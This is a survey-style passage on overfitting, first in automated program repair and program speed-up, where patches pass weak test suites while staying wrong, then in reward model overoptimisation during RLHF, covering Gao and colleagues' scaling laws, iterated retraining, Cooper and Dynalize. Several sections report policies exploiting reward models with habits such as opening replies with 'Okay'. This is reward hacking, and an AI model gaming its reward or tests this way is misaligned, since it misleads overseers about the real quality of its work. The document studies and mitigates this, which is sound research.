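Lim, Guizzo and Petke (2020) looked for overfitting in genetic improvement by using it to speed up ten Java programs of 14 to 52 lines. One program classified triangles and the other nine sorted lists. The researchers generated and tested 420,000 patches in 16 hours.

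Lim and colleagues guided the search with different test suites. Some were written by hand, and EvoSuite generated others, each aimed at one of four measures of *coverage*, which is how much of a program's code the tests exercise. For example, line coverage is the share of lines that run during testing, and branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of the program's decisions that occur during testing. They then ran the patches on a held-out suite.

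Some of the patches were valid and did not overfit. Among the generated suites, those aimed at branch coverage led to the least overfitting, though it was still substantial. The handwritten suites covered less of the code, yet their patches overfitted significantly less. Coverage was not a usable linear predictor of how much the patches overfitted.

A test suite with full coverage can still accept a broken program. For example, suppose a program sorts three numbers by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again, swapping any pair that is out of order. The comparisons are in a loop, so they all use the same lines of code. On the input 3, 1, 2, the program swaps twice and then makes one comparison without swapping, so this single test runs every line and takes both branches of the decision to swap.

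Deleting the third comparison makes the program faster but leaves the faulty sorting network described earlier, which sorts 3, 1, 2 but not 2, 3, 1. The suite's only test covers every line and branch and has a correct expected answer, but the faulty program still passes it.

### The dispute over coverage

Smith and colleagues had reported that patch quality rose with coverage. They used "coverage" differently from Lim, which is why the two results seem to conflict. Motwani and colleagues measured both the number of tests and the amount of code covered, which helps to explain the difference.

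| | Smith and colleagues | Motwani and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Repair student programs | Repair Java projects | Speed up small Java programs |
| Meaning of "coverage" | Share of the instructor's tests used | Share of statements run | Lines, branches and two related measures |
| Source of the suites compared | Random samples of one handwritten suite | Samples of developers' tests that kept every bug-revealing test | Suites generated for different coverage goals |
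| Effect on patches | More tests gave better patches | Tiny gain from more tests; coverage had little or a slightly negative effect | Coverage predicted overfitting poorly |

Smith's smallest samples contained a quarter of a suite of six to nine tests, so a tool might have only two or three to work with, and some of the tests that revealed the bug could be missing. The results suggest that when tests are very scarce, adding more from the same careful author helps. They don't show that covering more code helps, because Smith and colleagues didn't measure code coverage in those samples.

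Motwani and colleagues estimated the effects of test count and code coverage separately, using 45 bugs and 25 samples of tests for each bug. For GenProg, each extra test raised the predicted score by 0.02 points out of 100, while each extra percentage point of coverage lowered it by 0.02. Going from 20% to 80% coverage would therefore lower the score by only 1.2 points. For TrpAutoRepair, coverage had no detectable effect. But every sample kept all the tests that revealed the bug, and most patches already passed nearly all the held-out tests, which left little room for improvement. The experiment doesn't rule out a large benefit from adding a third or fourth test to a tiny suite.

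Lim's result concerns the choice between complete suites from the same generator. It suggests that developers should not rely on a high coverage score when they use such a suite to speed up a program. The study used only ten small programs, so coverage may matter more elsewhere.

The three studies' results are more consistent on who should write the tests. In Smith's experiment, patches made with the instructor's tests passed about 80% of the held-out tests, compared with about 50% for patches made with KLEE's tests. This comparison was not entirely fair, because swapping the suites also changed the tests used to judge the patches, and the tools patched different sets of bugs each time. Motwani and colleagues compared patches only for bugs that a tool could patch with either kind of suite. Developers' tests still gave better patches for GenProg (12 bugs) and TrpAutoRepair (13 bugs). The result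 was reversed for Par, but on only two bugs.

Correct programs supplied the expected answers for the generated tests in the two repair studies, so wrong answers don't explain why those tests were weak. The inputs are a more likely cause, as they were in the median example. The instructor had divided the possible inputs into groups that the program was required to handle differently and chosen one input from each, whereas KLEE chose inputs to reach different parts of the code.

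### Why passing programs are so often wrong

Correct patches are rare among those that pass the tests. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) examined all the patches that two newer tools, SPR and Prophet, could produce, and typically found no more than one correct patch for each bug. Patches that passed the tests were about ten times as common as correct ones with stronger test suites, and 100 to 1,000 times as common with weaker ones.

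Test suites that work well for developers can be much too weak for an automated search. A developer would not fix a failing gzip test by removing decompression, so the suite may have no test that would catch this. An automatic tool needs such a test or some other safeguard against the deletion.

Stronger tests can reject wrong patches, but they don't help if the tool can't produce a correct one. This probably explains much of what happened when Qi and colleagues reran GenProg. SPR's range of possible edits included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg's included only three of those patches. A wider range also includes more wrong patches, and the first patch SPR found that passed the tests was correct for only 12 of the 20 bugs. Prophet ranks patches using information about likely fixes that the tests don't contain, which it learned from developers' past fixes. It found correct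 patches for 14 bugs.

The evidence on search strength is less clear. A longer search has more chances to find a correct patch, but also more chances to find a wrong one that passes the tests. GenProg's search got little guidance from its scores, because most of the 105 bugs caused only one test to fail, and a patch's score rose only if it made that test pass. TrpAutoRepair, which made random edits, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg. None of these experiments varied the amount of search while keeping the tests, the program and the available edits the same, so they can't show how quickly overfitting grows as a search becomes more powerful.

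The quality of the starting program has two opposing effects. In Smith's experiment, programs that passed more tests before repair tended to pass more held-out tests afterwards, since most of their working code survived. But a better program has more working behaviour to lose. Motwani's Java programs failed fewer than 2% of the held-out tests before repair, so a patch that fixed the reported bug could easily break more than it fixed. When the search is for a faster program, the original is already correct, so any change to a required output makes it worse.

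## 2017 to 2024: Adding generated tests, and the missing expected answer

If wrong patches survive because a test suite is too small, the obvious remedy is to generate more tests. The survey chapter *Program Repair* (2022) describes two difficulties: finding an input that makes a wrong patch fail, and knowing the right answer for that input. Tools such as EvoSuite could already generate many inputs, so researchers tried several substitutes for the missing answers.

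### Copying the answer from the buggy program

EvoSuite records the output of the program it is given as the expected answer, so if the program has a bug, some of the expected answers are wrong. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a calculator that subtracts instead of adding whenever the first number is 10. The recorded answer for 5 and 5 is 10, which is right, but the recorded answer for 10 and 8 is 2, so a correct patch, which returns 18, fails that test.

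Tests written by language models can have the same fault. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted bugs in three Python projects and found that 8% to 17% of the generated tests enforced a bug, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed one.

Yu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of overfitting:

- *Regression introduction*: the patch breaks behaviour that was right before.
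- *Incomplete fixing*: the patch corrects some of the inputs that trigger the bug but not all of them.

A patch can both introduce a regression and leave the bug partly unfixed. Tests whose expected answers are copied from the buggy program's output can catch the regression, because the buggy program is right on those inputs. But they miss the incomplete fix, because a test that expects the buggy output passes as long as the bug remains.

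### Choosing the patch that changes least

Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017) had already tried two ways of using such tests in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*. They used 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects. One method, MinImpact, worked with jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg. jGenProg kept searching for two hours instead of stopping at the first patch that passed the developers' tests. EvoSuite then generated tests from the buggy program, and MinImpact chose the patch that failed the fewest of them.

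MinImpact couldn't reject every patch that failed a generated test, because some generated tests record the buggy behavior as correct, and a correct patch has to fail those. For one bug, the correct patch failed an average of 1.1 generated tests per run.

jGenProg could patch 27 of the bugs, and 30 runs on each gave 810 patches. MinImpact changed 615 of them but never turned a wrong patch into a correct one. It also did some harm. jGenProg alone had fixed five bugs correctly, and for four of those, MinImpact chose a wrong patch in about half the runs. Picking the patch with the fewest failures favours small changes in behaviour, including those that leave most of the bug in place. Yu and colleagues called the overall results "disappointing".

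### UnsatGuided: discarding tests that contradict trusted ones

The other method, UnsatGuided, tries to remove the invalid tests. It works with Nopol, a tool that repairs `if` conditions by turning the tests into logical constraints and asking a solver for a condition that satisfies them all. If a generated test makes the constraints impossible to satisfy, its expected answer is probably wrong. The procedure is:

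1. Run Nopol with the developers' tests. If it finds no patch, stop.
2. Use EvoSuite to generate tests from the buggy program for the files that the patch changes.
3. Add one generated test to the suite and run Nopol again, allowing twice the time that the first patch took.
4. If Nopol finds a patch, keep the test and the new patch. Otherwise discard the test.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every generated test, then return the latest patch.

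Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should add 1 to the numbers from 1 to 7 and subtract 1 from all others:

```
def f(x):
    if x > 0 and x < 5:   # should be x < 8
        return x + 1
    return x - 1
```

The table compares the intended results with those of the buggy program and two wrong patches.

| x | Intended | Buggy program | Patch: x < 10 | Patch: x < 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
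| 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Suppose the developers' tests are f(0) = −1, f(1) = 2, f(7) = 8 and f(10) = 9. Nopol might return the condition x > 0 and x < 10, which passes all four tests but breaks f(8) and f(9). EvoSuite then generates f(5) = 4, which records the buggy program's wrong output. The solver here can only build conditions that select an unbroken range of numbers. The developers' tests put 1 and 7 inside the range, so 5 must be inside too. No condition can satisfy the new test, so UnsatGuided discards it. The next generated test, f(8) = 7, is valid because the buggy program handles 8 correctly. It is compatible with the developers' tests and forces the solver to replace x < 10 with the correct x < 8.

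The method fails with slightly different developers' tests. If they are f(0) = −1, f(1) = 2, f(6) = 7 and f(8) = 7, Nopol might return x > 0 and x < 7, which leaves the bug in place for 7. The generated test f(7) = 6 records that bug but contradicts no other test, so UnsatGuided keeps it, and the suite then rejects the correct condition. UnsatGuided can detect a wrong answer only where the developers' tests already determine the right one.

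### Results for the two kinds of overfitting

In the 2018 study, Nopol patched 42 of the 224 bugs. To judge the patches, Yu and colleagues corrected the generated tests using the developers' fixed programs, which UnsatGuided never used. At least 26 of the original patches overfitted, six of them in both ways. The table shows how UnsatGuided changed the number of tests the patches failed, averaged over up to 30 runs per bug.

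| | Regression introduction | Incomplete fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Original patches with the problem | 19 | 13 |
| Fewer failures | 16 | 2 |
| No change | 2 | 9 |
| More failures | 1 | 2 |

For six bugs, all the regressions disappeared in every run, but one patch that had caused no regressions before now caused some. The two improvements in incomplete fixing were only about one failing test each. One of the two patches that got worse had failed 49 tests at first and then failed about 18 more on average.

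EvoSuite generated invalid tests for 17 of the 42 bugs. UnsatGuided removed all of these tests for four of the 17 bugs and kept all or nearly all of them for the other 13. In each of those 13 cases, the original patch was an incomplete fix, so the developers' tests had not determined the right answer, as in the f(7) example.

The generated tests also lacked inputs that would have exposed some wrong patches. The researchers read Nopol's original patches and found another 14 that were wrong but failed none of the tests, even after the expected answers were corrected.

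Two of Nopol's patches were already correct, and UnsatGuided added a third. The program behind the third should throw an error only when the product of two values, `fa * fb`, is greater than zero, but it also did so when the product was exactly zero. Nopol's original patch ran the faulty check, `fa * fb >= 0`, only if `fa * fb < 0`. Both conditions can't hold at once, so the program never threw the error. With UnsatGuided, Nopol ran the check only if `fa * fb != 0`, which combines with the old condition to give the correct rule. It found this patch in 21 of 30 runs. This may have been partly luck, because the original patch had not failed any of the generated tests. The extra constraints apparently led the solver to a different condition without ruling out the old one.

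EvoSuite's inputs are much more useful when the expected answers are right. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* describes tests that EvoSuite and a similar tool, Randoop, generated from the developers' fixed programs. These tests exposed 274 of the 381 patches (72%) that people had judged wrong. They also showed that ten patches published as correct were wrong. During a repair, however, there is no fixed program to supply the answers.

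### Opad: checking for crashes and memory errors

Crashes and memory errors are wrong in almost any program, so a tool can recognise them as failures without an expected answer. *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) introduced Opad, a tool that uses these failures to filter patches for C programs. Opad produces inputs by *fuzzing*, which means altering existing inputs at random and continuing to alter those that reach new parts of the code. It then runs the patched program on the new inputs and checks for crashes and memory errors, such as an attempt to use memory that the program has already released.

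A patched program may also crash because of an old, unrelated bug, so Opad compares it with the buggy version. It rejects a patch if, on any test, the patched program crashes where the buggy one did not, or causes more memory errors or leaks.

In one case, Opad caught bad patches for a bug in the image library libtiff. A condition was too loose, so the program ran a clean-up routine on some well-formed images as well as damaged ones. Several repair tools tried to fix this by adding `&& 0` to the condition or making an equivalent change, so the routine never ran. The patched program passed the developers' tests, but when Opad tried damaged images, it used a leftover garbage value to look up an item in memory and crashed. Opad rejected 13 such patches from SPR, which then found the correct one.

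Yang and colleagues tried Opad on patches for 45 bugs in the GenProg benchmark. It rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches, or 75%. However, 248 of the 321 were for a single libtiff bug, mostly because SPR kept proposing patches after each rejection. Opad also rejected the correct patch for that bug, because the repaired program got far enough to reach an obsolete check that made it crash. On the other 44 bugs, Opad rejected 73 of 179 overfitted patches, or 41%.

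SPR alone fixed 11 of the bugs correctly. Adding the crash check raised the number to 12, but adding the memory checks as well lowered it to 10, because the memory checks rejected the correct patches for two PHP bugs.

This kind of check can't detect a program that runs normally but returns a wrong answer. The faulty median program from the earlier example returns 2 for 6, 2, 8 without crashing, so Opad wouldn't reject it however many new inputs it tried. Opad also misses incomplete fixes, even when the bug is a crash. If a patch prevents only some of the crashes, the remaining ones occurred in the buggy version too, so Opad doesn't count them.

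Yang and colleagues also investigated how much a better oracle would have helped. For nine of the 45 bugs, some of the generated inputs made the buggy and correct programs behave differently, so a better oracle could have used them. For one of these bugs, all 1,312 inputs did. For the other 36 bugs, no input revealed a difference, although Opad had generated thousands for many of them.

### Taking the expected behaviour from bug reports

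Researchers later applied co-evolution to program repair again, using weaker oracles than Arcuri and Yao's formal specifications. *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) describes a system that evolves patches and inputs together but judges the results only by whether the program crashes. In *Evolutionary Testing for Program Repair* (2024), Ruan, Nguyen and colleagues used users' bug reports, which real projects often have, as a source of oracles.

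They took 59 Defects4J bugs for which an existing tool, ARJA, could find patches that passed the developers' tests. For each bug, they read the bug report and tried to write a check that would make the program throw a special error whenever it misbehaved as described. They succeeded for 39 bugs. Of those 39 reports, 20 said that the program should not throw a particular error, 12 gave a general condition on a result or an intermediate value, six gave specific bounds, and one named another piece of code that should produce the same output.

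The other 20 bugs had no usable description. Six had no report. Seven reports contained only a single failing test, six didn't specify precisely when the behaviour was wrong, and one contained a suggested fix but no description of the problem.

Their tool, EvoRepair, then alternates between patches and tests:

1. Evolve patches until 20 of them pass every current test or ten minutes have passed.
2. If there are 20 patches, evolve tests against them for one minute. The search favours tests that reach the patched code and the check, by different routes if possible.
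3. Remove any patch that triggers the check's special error, and add the test that exposed it to the suite.
4. Return to step 1, using both the surviving and the removed patches as starting material. Stop after two hours.

Ruan and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of a real bug. A function takes two numbers, p and d, and returns d/(d − 2). It divides by zero when d is 2 and returns a negative number when d is 1. The check, based on the bug report, requires a result between zero and the largest number the computer can store. All four patches in the table pass the developers' test, in which p is 0.49 and d is 2.

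| Patch | New test: p = 0.6, d = 2 | New test: p = 0.49, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| d/(d − 2) if p > 0.5, otherwise 0 | infinite: fails | 0: passes |
| d/(d − 1) | 2: passes | infinite: fails |
| d/(d − 2) unless d = 2, then 1 | 1: passes | −1: fails |
| d/(d − 2) if d > 2, otherwise 1 | 1: passes | 1: passes |

The search begins with the first two patches, and the test with d = 2 removes the first. The next round produces the third patch, and the test with d = 1 removes the second and third. Another round produces the fourth, which is correct. The tests didn't need individual expected answers because one rule covered them all. But the rule is loose, since a function that always returned 1 would also satisfy it on every input, and only the developers' own tests could rule that function out.

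Over ten runs on each of the 39 bugs, EvoRepair generated about 14,500 patches and removed 69% of them. It found a correct patch for eight bugs, compared with seven for ARJA, which didn't have the checks. The clearer gain was in the number of patches left over, as EvoRepair never kept more than 20 for a bug, while ARJA produced over 200 on average.

Many wrong patches still survived. For 33 bugs, EvoRepair found patches that passed all the tests, but for 25 of those bugs it never found a correct patch. Ruan and colleagues also examined 162 runs that had found patches in several rounds and ended with at least one surviving patch. In 71 of those runs, the generated tests never removed a patch. About half of the checks required only that the program not throw a particular error, so a patch can pass them by returning an arbitrary value.

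People still had to do much of the work. Ruan and colleagues wrote every check by hand, and two of them verified each one against its bug report. They had tried tools that automatically extract rules from code comments, but these did poorly on the bug reports in early trials. They suggest that people who report bugs could write the checks themselves. A developer would still have to read up to 20 surviving patches and decide whether any was right.

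### What co-evolution can add

These experiments support a more general argument about co-evolution. New inputs are easy to generate, even if many turn out to be useless, but trusted answers require someone to write a specification, state a rule or fix the program. Since an input alone doesn't determine what a program should do, evolving tests can add information about the specification only where the expected answers contain some.

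If the expected answers come from a formal specification, every new input can reveal a new error. If they come from a rule in a bug report, new inputs can reveal only violations of that rule. If they are copied from the program's own output, new inputs can reveal only that a patch has changed the program's behavior, which is useful where that behavior was right and harmful where it was wrong. UnsatGuided discarded some wrong answers without human help, but it could do so only because the developers' tests already contradicted them.

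If the argument holds for language models, a model that writes its own tests will benefit from them only to the extent that its expected answers are more reliable than the programs they are used to check. This is possible in principle, since working out the median of 6, 2 and 8 is easier than writing a program that handles every case. But expected answers are a weak point for language models too. *Nexus* (2025) reports that, across six sets of programming problems, the expected output was at fault in 80% to 91% of the incorrect tests that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, wrote from problem descriptions.

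## 2022 to 2026: Reward models, first fixed and then retrained with the policy

A reward model, like a fixed test suite, is based on a limited sample. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made this comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describing overfitting as a special case of optimising a proxy too hard, where the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples.

### A gold model in place of people

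Finding the point where a rising reward stops reflecting quality requires trustworthy scores for many answers, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a large reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions. The researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

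They optimised with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n*, which leaves the policy unchanged. In best-of-n, the policy writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The KL divergence then depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm.

In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R follows these curves:

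- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly early optimisation produces gains, and β sets how quickly the proxy's faults reduce them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration.

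| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 147 answers gives the best result, and choosing from 60,000 is hardly better than choosing from four. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7, and the whole gain is gone by d = 7.4.

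Gao and colleagues consider four ways in which optimising a proxy can go wrong. One is random noise. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average will typically be only 1 point better than average. Such noise halves the improvement but can't make the policy worse. The second is that the policy produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, and they attribute the later decline mainly to this. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Third, a proxy can reward a feature that merely tends to accompany quality, which would look much like noise in these experiments. Finally, a policy could manipulate the proxy, but the researchers thought their models were too weak for that.

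Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but collecting four times as many did. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence and only had the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

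The gold model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment. These experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model's labels, but not any gap between those labels and what people want.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to reference answers. Correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) kept the gold-model setup and found that scoring answers with several proxies at once reduced the problem.

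Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The √K part matches the early rise in Gao's curves, since √K is d. The log M part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. In their model, quality follows a bell curve, and the best of N random draws from a bell curve improves only as √(log N).

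Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while √M explained 80.3%. Log M explained 99.0%, but the results for larger proxies favoured √(log M). The peak grows very slowly either way. The simplest version of the formula predicts that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

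The theory assumes that which answers are compared doesn't depend on how good they are. It therefore doesn't cover what happens when developers collect new comparisons of answers the policy has learned to write.

### Where a reward model differs from a test suite

If every expected answer in a test suite is right, a correct program passes every test, so the suite's only possible error is accepting wrong programs. Adding another correct test may reject some of those wrong programs and never rejects a correct one, so it never makes the suite worse.

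A reward model scores some bad answers too high and some good answers too low. Because the same weights produce every score, training on new comparisons can also change the scores of unrelated answers. For example, early comparisons might teach a reward model that one-line answers are bad. The policy stops writing them, so the next batch of comparisons contains none. Nothing in that batch marks one-line answers as bad, so a reward model trained only on it may score them highly again.

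A reward model's scores also have no natural maximum. Once a program passes every test, further optimization can't raise its test score, but it can usually raise a reward model's score. Gao's proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, even as the gold scores fell.

On the other hand, a reward model can score answers that no test covers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that automatic checkers need a known answer or specification for each problem, while reward models can also score answers to new questions. But many reward models become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or reasoning format changes, and training a policy can change the format.

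These differences make one failure of co-evolution, disengagement, less likely, because a reward model rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score. However, the differences in score may be mostly noise, and GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Forgetting is more likely, as the one-line answers show, and so is cycling, because a policy can return to an old exploit once the reward model has forgotten it.

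When a reward model is retrained, rising scores are no better evidence of progress than they were in competitive co-evolution. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores. Typically, a lead of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, whether the scores are 1 and 2 or 101 and 102. A retrained model's scores are therefore not directly comparable with its predecessor's.

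Wrong labels have less of an advantage here than in competitive co-evolution, where tests score points by making programs fail. Developers usually train a reward model to agree with its labels, not to make the policy fail. But this training doesn't search for ways the policy exploits the reward model, so the reward model can learn about an exploit only if the new comparisons include it and whoever labels them recognises it as a fault.

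### Four rounds of retraining

Training from human preferences is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In *iterated* RLHF, developers repeatedly collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Some developers already did this in 2022. Using their formula, Gao and colleagues estimated that a policy that covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, reaches a gold score βd log k higher than if it covered d in one round.

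In the reinforcement learning example above, one long run to d = 7.4 lost the entire gain. Four rounds covering the same total distance would end with a gold score of 5.1. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same, so that every round raises the gold score as much as the first, and that the distances from each round can be added together. Gao and colleagues left testing both assumptions to future work.

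In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. They also measured quality by the gold model's scores on 2,000 unseen instructions.

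Retraining the reward model reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores beyond that point. The gap between the proxy and gold scores also narrowed. But most methods gained little after the third round, and every method still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

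The best method trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, much as de Jong's archive kept old tests. Much of its advantage probably came from having more labels, and keeping old comparisons may have mattered less. Wolf and colleagues also tried a mixture of old and new comparisons limited to the size of a single round, and it did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. By the fourth round, the full collection was four times as large as either of these.

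They also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old data. With the small reward models, averaging the scores or the weights of all the models so far was not significantly better than using the latest one. With the larger ones, taking the average or lowest score worked almost as well by the fourth round as training on the full collection of comparisons.

Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most reliable approach. A policy that continued from the previous round, as Gao's estimate assumes, overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score that did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had also become less varied, which left later training less to choose between. These rounds were long enough for the policy to overoptimise, so the result doesn't refute Gao's estimate for short rounds, but it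 does show that a better reward model may not repair a policy that has already overoptimised.

The gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment can't reveal any fault that the reward models learned from the gold model.

### Updating the reward model at every step

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained the policy and the reward model together. They used 10,000 mathematics problems with known answers and gave the reward model the known answer when it scored a response. After each batch of responses, they updated the policy with GRPO and trained the reward model on pairs of right and wrong responses.

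The system used the known answers to create fresh labels. For the right response in each pair, it chose one that Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, had matched to the known answer. A language model then rewrote that response to end with a wrong result, and Math-Verify confirmed that the result was wrong.

Math-Verify suits this job because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. In a trial on 1,098 responses, 345 of the 360 it accepted were right. But it rejected 204 of the 549 right responses, often because it couldn't extract an answer from an unusual format. So a checker can reject correct work even when it has the right expected answer.

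The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of mathematics problems, which served as the external measure of quality. Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.91 for the fixed reward model with Qwen, but the five scores they list average 29.2. All the averages here are calculated from the individual scores.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
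| Math-Verify alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Updated reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With the fixed reward model, accuracy on one of the problem sets collapsed after about 120 training steps, while the training reward jumped to nearly its maximum of 1. With the updated model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

Updating the reward model clearly prevented the collapse, but doing so beat Math-Verify alone by only about half a point. The labels used for the updates depended on the known answers, which Math-Verify could use directly. Cooper is therefore good evidence that fresh, reliable labels can protect a reward model, but weaker evidence that a reward model is worth adding when such labels exist.

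An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted the collapse. The fixed reward model judged 89.4% of responses correctly on a standard benchmark before the policy exploited it, and the updated model scored about 89.7% on that benchmark throughout training.

### Penalties written during training

Counselling replies and short stories have no known answers to check against. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, left the reward model unchanged and subtracted penalties for bad habits that appeared during training. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

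1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent responses and their scores.
2. If it finds an undesirable habit that the reward model seems to favour, it writes a description of the habit, which becomes a new penalty.
3. A smaller language model checks every response against the current penalties. Each match lowers the reward by 0.5.
4. The system drops a penalty once none of the responses in a training step triggers it.

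The fresh labels therefore come from two other language models, not from people. Each penalty is separate from the reward model's weights, so adding one can't disturb the old scores the way retraining can. Penalties resemble added tests in this respect, but unlike a correct test, a penalty can count against a good response. For example, starting a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when most replies do it. Dropping unused penalties could also lead to forgetting, although GLM 5.2 can write a penalty again if the habit it targeted returns.

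Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each task. They measured quality with two outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench Creative Writing for stories.

| Benchmark score | Reward model alone | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, final | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Stories, best | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, final | 54.8 | 60.5 |

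The reward model itself gave higher scores to the policies trained without penalties. Those policies had learned conspicuous habits. About 60% of their counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained "galactic". More than 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits Dynalize identified.

GLM 5.2 also judged the counselling benchmark, so it might have favoured replies without the habits it had singled out. But a different judge, Kimi K3, produced the same ranking, with final scores of 3.54 without penalties and 4.06 with them.

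The researchers also used their findings to retrain the counselling reward model. They paired responses that had triggered penalties with penalty-free responses to the same prompts, choosing ones that the original reward model had scored highly. This added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so. The reward model's accuracy on its usual test barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy against the retrained model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

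Most of the exploits in the new run were different from the earlier ones. The retraining may well have closed the known loopholes, but the policy found others. Wolf and colleagues had asked whether iterated RLHF might fall into a recurring cycle. This result looks more like a large supply of new exploits than a return to old ones, but it comes from a single round of retraining. The new pairs also used the original reward model to identify good responses, so they could pass on faults that nobody had noticed.

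### One set of weights for two roles

The policy and the reward model can also be the same model. *SPARK* (2025) starts from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where each response comes with a verdict. It reuses the responses and verdicts to train the same model to judge answers and to reflect on its mistakes. *SPARK* reports substantial improvements on mathematical, reward-modelling and general benchmarks, and describes a feedback loop in which judgement and reasoning improve each other.

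*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) tested whether this approach carries over to programming. The researchers froze the weights of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, and trained only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights. The training problems were 311 short Python tasks from the MBPP collection. The held-out problems were another 100 from MBPP and the 164 in HumanEval, a separate benchmark.

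The baseline used GRPO alone. Each program's reward was the share of the problem's unit tests that it passed, minus a penalty for errors such as crashes. The combined run did the same, then trained the same adapter on further examples made from the programs and their test results. *SPARK* has three kinds of extra task, and Batjargal and Tomuro weighted them very unequally:

- *Repair* had a weight of 1.00. The model saw a failing program and its error message and had to produce a correct program. The target was another program from the same batch that had passed, or MBPP's own solution if there was none.
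- *Choosing the better of two programs* had a weight of 0.05.
- *Saying whether a single program is correct* had a weight of 0, because the one-word answers were so unlike the programs that the model had to write.

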